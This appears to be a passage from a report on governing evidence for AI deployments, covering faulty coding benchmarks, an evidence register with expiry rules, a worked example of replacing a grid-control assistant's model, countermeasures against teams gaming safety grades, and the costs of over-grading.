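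The audit covered the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. Even so, it found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, while a two-point lead between models amounts to only ten problems. Faulty tests lower a model's score and earlier exposure to the problems raises it, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Later in 2026, it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro after an audit found faulty tasks there too. In September, the research organisation Epoch AI rated the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

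When scores stop rising and different models fail the same problems, the test may be faulty. Someone should then read the failed attempts to check whether the solutions were actually wrong. If an audit finds serious faults, the organisation also has to find earlier decisions that relied on the scores. For example, a company that chose a coding assistant because of a two-point lead should compare the candidates again on its own work.

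### The evidence register

R-BED's evidence register is meant to show which decisions a change affects. Each entry records:

- the claim, the test that supports it and the remaining uncertainty
- the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools, permissions, data and safeguards
- the conditions of the test, its date and the owner of the evidence
- a date for review and, if needed, a later date on which the evidence expires
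- events that would make the evidence invalid, and the reassessment they would require
- the parts of the system on which the evidence depends, and the authorisations that depend on the evidence

These parts belong to the system, so an organisation could keep perfect entries and still overlook a faulty benchmark. Its list of events that invalidate the evidence should therefore include the discovery of serious faults in the benchmark.

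When part of the system changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence depends on that part. Srivastava suggests these defaults:

| How much the evidence depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

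"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can't support a new decision until someone repeats the test, though it can support the existing authorisation until a fixed deadline. Invalid evidence supports nothing, and any claim that relied on it becomes unresolved again. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so teams can't avoid work by leaving the list empty.

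An authorisation can't last longer than the evidence it depends on. Once it expires, the use it covered has to stop, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the operator approves its assistant until 31 March and nobody renews the approval, staff have to stop using the assistant on 1 April. Otherwise an approval for one winter could become permanent because nobody reviewed it.

This rule can cause harm if people depend on a system and its approval lapses because a manager is on holiday. An approver can record a temporary exception, but it is better to start the renewal early and have a tested way of working without the system. Srivastava's illustrative time limits on an authorisation range from 90 days for uses that need the closest monitoring to a year for those that need the least.

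Srivastava acknowledges that the register can miss a large change made up of many small patches, each of which has little effect on the evidence alone. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found a similar problem with the 737, which regulators first certified in 1967. The rules for changed aircraft worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects. An operator could require a full retest after every fifth patch, or whenever a short fixed test gives a different result.

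Suppliers may also call an update minor when it changes the system's behaviour a lot, so the organisation should judge the size of a change itself.

### Replacing the grid assistant's model

Suppose the grid assistant is authorised to advise staff in the northern control room until 31 March. In January, its supplier replaces the underlying language model. The operator treats this as a major change and looks up its four pieces of evidence.

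| Evidence | Dependence on the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe advice in 300 simulated incidents | Critical | Invalid |
| Staff refused 46 of 50 planted errors | Relevant | Retest |
| In a drill, a supervisor noticed repeated bad advice within ten minutes | Peripheral | Review |
| Engineers found no connection to the breakers | None; it depends on the network | No effect |

The claim that unsafe advice is rare is now unresolved. The operator's earlier limit of about one harmful incident every three years no longer holds, and the only figure left is the 17% upper bound on how often staff miss bad advice. With 200 incidents a year, that bound alone would allow up to 34 harmful incidents a year. The new model may be much safer than the old one, but the operator has no evidence of that yet.

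Under R-BED's rules, the operator can't keep the new version in full use. A restricted trial isn't possible either, because the interlock protects registered line crews but doesn't prevent a blackout caused by bad advice about which lines to disconnect.

The operator therefore keeps using the old version, if the supplier still offers it, and has the new one write recommendations that staff don't see. Otherwise, staff work without an assistant. Meanwhile, the laboratory tests the new model on 300 new incidents. If the laboratory had published the first set, the new model might have been trained on those incidents.

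The operator also repeats the planted-error test, using mistakes the new model makes. Staff may have learned to spot the old model's odd phrasing, and more fluent mistakes could be harder to catch. The supervisor's drill needs only a review, and nobody has to inspect the network again. If the new results meet the limits, the head of network operations can sign a new authorisation with its own expiry date.

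A minor update would have required retesting the simulations and reviewing the planted-error test, while a patch would have required only reviewing the simulations. The register's main advantage over repeating every test after every change is that smaller changes require less checking.

Nobody has shown that organisations can maintain such registers at scale. In Srivastava's invented refund example, a major model change invalidates one of four pieces of evidence and leaves another untouched. Srivastava chose the dependencies to produce this result, so the example illustrates how the rules work but doesn't measure how much effort they would save.

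### Gaming and ritual compliance

A higher level means more work, so teams have a reason to describe a use as less serious than it is. They can also fill in every field of a record without thinking about any of them. Navaie calls this ritualisation and cites research on how safety procedures can keep their form while losing their substance. A signature is also weak evidence if refusing to sign could damage someone's career. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard of signs that Boeing staff who made certification decisions for the FAA were under undue pressure.

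ECAISA has seven countermeasures:

- random audits of accepted papers and funded projects
- independent checks of major claims chosen by lottery
- digital fingerprints of important files, which reveal later changes
- a public channel for reporting errors, with a stated policy on corrections
- a public log of withheld material
- a minimum set of contents for red-team reports
- disclosure of any special access that outside researchers don't have

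Random audits deter cheating only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. Suppose a team saves two weeks by choosing too low a level and loses ten weeks if an auditor finds out. If the organisation audits 10% of results, the expected penalty is one week, so the team still gains a week on average. The organisation would need to audit more than 20% of results or increase the penalty. Repeated cheating is easier to catch. A team that cheats on 20 results has an 88% chance of having at least one of them audited, even at the 10% rate.

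The lottery covers only claims in ECAISA's two highest tiers, so a laboratory could keep its strongest claims out of the draw by labelling them as lower-tier, although Navaie argues that the lottery prevents this. Organisations should therefore also audit results with low grades. These audits can be quick, since the auditor only has to compare the recorded use with how people have used the result.

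A public correction channel can reveal problems that auditors miss, because people who use a result may notice errors long after it was approved. Complaints and replies stay visible, so ignoring a known error becomes embarrassing. For secret results, an organisation can run the channel internally, as long as complaints also go to someone outside the team.

These measures make convincing but empty records more expensive to produce and easier to detect. A determined organisation with plenty of money could still produce them, and Navaie doesn't claim otherwise. No venue, funder or laboratory has tested the full set of measures in a trial. One simple check is to look for anything inconvenient in the record. Navaie treats a list of uncertainties as a warning sign if it names no way the result could fail.

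### The cost of over-grading

Managers who fear blame may put everything at the top level. A two-day experiment can then wait a month for an outside reviewer, and reviewers have less time for the results that need them most.

Suppose a laboratory has 400 hours of expert review a year and four real Level 4 results, each needing 80 hours. It has enough time to review all four properly. If it also grades 16 lesser results at Level 4 to be safe and divides the time equally, each of the 20 gets 20 hours, so the four dangerous results get only a quarter of the review they need.

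The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that a staff shortage may have left too few FAA specialists involved in the 737 MAX. When experts are scarce, grading a dangerous function too low can keep them from examining it, and giving too many other functions high grades can leave them no time for it. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for attempts to refute important claims. This would pay for more checking, but training more experts would take years.

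When a use is close to the line between two levels and an error could kill someone, choosing the higher level makes sense. That doesn't justify a high level for a use far from the line. A rising share of results at Level 4, with quick approvals and few objections, suggests people are over-grading. Anyone should be able to propose a lower level in writing, and someone outside the team should decide within a few days.

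An organisation with too few reviewers may be tempted to lower some correct grades to fit its budget. For monitoring, Srivastava instead funds the most serious items first and reserves part of the budget for random audits. Unfunded items keep their grade and go on a list for the governance committee, so senior managers can see which risks nobody is watching.
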